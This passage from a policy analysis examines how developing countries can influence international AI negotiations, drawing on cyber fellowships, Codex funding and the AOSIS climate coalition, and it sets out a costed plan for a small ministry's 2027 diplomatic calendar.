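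GFCE reports that women made 37% of interventions at the first session in 2021 and 53% at the last one in July 2025. The choice of starting point flatters the result, since women had already made 42% at a session of an earlier working group in February 2020. EU Cyber Direct's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship* adds that fellows made 15% of those interventions by women, so their share of the total was small:

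0.42 × 0.15 = 0.063, or about 6% of all interventions

The count includes women from rich countries, so it does not show how much speaking by developing countries increased. It also leaves out what the fellows asked for and whether they got it.

The outcome was mixed. In a webinar published by Digital Watch (2025), the Ghanaian delegate Emmanuella Darkwah called the talks a success because they were inclusive and many people from the Global South took part. But Madeline Murphy Hall of Microsoft complained that the section on international law had hardly advanced in five years, although about 40 states had published positions on it. Governments had been divided on the subject from the start, and wider participation could not resolve the dispute. Developing countries did get a dedicated group on capacity building in the permanent body that follows the talks, though nobody has traced this to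 the fellows.

The fellowship is continuing under the new body. The technology policy think tank interface lists six donor governments, and GFCE's list has a seventh, the United States.

### How AI diplomacy compares

| What helped elsewhere | Older example | AI diplomacy so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled staff | Small islands in the climate talks | The G77 at the UN, with no equivalent at the summits |
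| One shared demand | Deep emissions cuts | Capacity building, with no agreed sum or payer |
| Early drafting | AOSIS's 1994 protocol | G77 requests in March 2025, months before the final UN text |
| The same delegates for years | Small states' UN ambassadors | Too early to judge, though Kenya has a standing technology envoy |
| Paid attendance | Codex and the cyber fellowship | Some help for the Global Dialogue, with no published total |

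In AI diplomacy, developing countries have had the most influence in early drafting at the UN, where the G77 got part of what it asked for. Nothing comparable has happened at the summits. Even a delegate with funded travel and a good proposal would have reached New Delhi too late to change India's text, which was already final.

Nearly every developing country supports capacity building, but this shared demand is weak because a government can claim to have met it with a webinar. In climate negotiations, AOSIS asked for a specific percentage cut in emissions by a set date. An AI equivalent might be to ask for a fixed number of computing hours each year for every least developed country. Other governments would have to accept, reduce or refuse that request.

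Training for AI negotiators exists on a small scale. UNIDIR's Women in AI Fellowship brought 33 women diplomats from 32 countries to Geneva for a week in 2025 (UNIDIR, *Working towards more representative, more effective AI governance*, 2025). In June 2026 it had 33 fellows, from 32 countries and one regional organisation (UNIDIR, 2026). The course covers technical, legal and ethical questions, with a focus on international peace and security. The AI summits and the Global Dialogue both exclude military AI, so part of the training applies to other negotiations, though the technical basics should be useful in any of them.

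UNIDIR describes what it taught, but there seems to be no public record of which fellows later negotiated on AI, how often they spoke or what they proposed. The same information is missing for the training places that China has promised. Organisers could fill this gap with little effort by asking participants a year later which meetings they had attended and whether they still worked on AI.

The cyber fellowship has the better design for influence, because it pays for delegates to attend the negotiations as well as the training. A similar scheme for AI would train delegates in New York in the days before the May 2027 Dialogue and then bring the same people back. Codex has a useful rule for choosing them. Governments had to name the delegate, rank the meetings they wanted and explain how they would prepare. A country whose delegate had not reported back by the deadline got no support the following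 year.

Such a fund would not need much money. Dividing the first Codex fund's receipts by its participants gives a rough cost for each:

$9.3 million ÷ 1,168 = about $8,000

That figure includes some training and overheads. Prices have risen a lot since 2009, though a two-day meeting needs fewer hotel nights, so $10,000 is a reasonable guess for 2027. One delegate from each of the 44 countries on the February 2026 list of least developed countries would then cost:

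44 × $10,000 = $440,000 a year

Donors could provide this sum far more easily than the $3 billion proposed for AI capacity. The Codex evidence suggests that it would increase attendance but lead to few drafts, unless part of the money also paid someone in the home country to prepare.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Small states do well where they have a vote or a veto, but they have few chances to use either in AI diplomacy. Summit declarations never come to a vote, and a General Assembly vote cannot require a company to delay releasing a model.

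Codex standards also affect trade in a way that AI declarations do not, because World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their food regulations on them. A Ghanaian delegate who changes a standard may change what Ghanaian exporters can sell. No trade agreement gives the New Delhi Declaration a similar effect, and private developers who are not part of the negotiations decide most of what it covers.

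Long delays are also riskier in AI negotiations because the technology changes quickly. AOSIS first proposed an international scheme to pay for climate losses in 1991, and governments agreed to create a fund for them 31 years later, in 2022. After even five years, the length of the cyber talks, a proposed clause on AI may cover systems that nobody uses any more. Negotiators therefore have more reason to make demands about procedure, such as who receives warnings or test results, than about particular models.

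The record of older negotiations probably also makes influence look easier to gain than it is, because researchers study AOSIS for what it achieved and give less attention to coalitions that failed. AI texts are newer, though, and contain little wording that governments have already agreed. This helps newcomers, since an early proposal has fewer established phrases to displace.

### Two officials and the calendar for 2027

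Suppose that a lower-middle-income country has two officials working on AI, no national AI strategy, and small missions in New York and Geneva. It has not joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. Each official works 220 days a year, and three-quarters of that goes on domestic business:

2 × 220 × 0.25 = 110 days for diplomacy

The travel budget is $20,000, enough for two trips. The staff days below are assumptions, and the travel costs use the $10,000 estimate.

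| Task in 2027 | Staff days | Travel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree one demand with four or five similar governments | 15 | None | Yes |
| Consultations and the Global Dialogue, New York, 3–4 May | 30 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Written comments for the Geneva summit in June, where the local mission attends | 12 | None | Yes, if invited |
| A trip from the capital to the Geneva summit | 8 | $10,000 | No |
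| Review of the Global Digital Compact, from September | 25 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Meetings of the World AI Cooperation Organization | 15 | $10,000 | No |
| A week of training in Geneva | 7 | $10,000 without a sponsor | Only if somebody else pays |
| Reports and handover notes | 10 | None | Yes |

Doing everything would take 122 days and cost $50,000. The tasks marked "yes" take 92 days and cost $20,000, which leaves 18 days for training or a last-minute draft.

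New York should be the ministry's first priority because governments must try to agree on common understandings there, and the ministry can work through the G77, whose negotiators already know the process. The ministry needs to start at once. Consultations for the 2026 session began six months ahead, and the same lead time for May 2027 would have meant starting in November 2026.

The demand should be small enough that the officials can check whether it has been met. They could ask, for example, that any international system for reporting serious AI incidents send warnings to a named contact in every government at the same time. Security agencies may refuse to share an unfixed software flaw with 193 governments, since one leak would help attackers. The officials therefore need a fallback, such as a warning as soon as a fix exists.

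One official should handle all the negotiations and make both trips, so that other delegates get to know her. Her colleague can find out which AI systems the country's hospitals and tax office use, which would give her facts that no other delegate has. Both need a one-page mandate from the minister before May, or she may still be waiting for a reply from the capital when the decisions are made.

A government mainly worried about the most dangerous systems might instead spend the autumn on the international institution that Finland and Norway want governments to explore, especially if talks on its design begin. A founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization should probably pay for a trip to any meeting that settles the organization's voting rules or budget.

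The officials should send the demand in writing, with a date, and keep every draft that follows. If the wording appears in a later version, they can show where it came from. If it is still missing after May, they have until September to find more allies or ask for something smaller.
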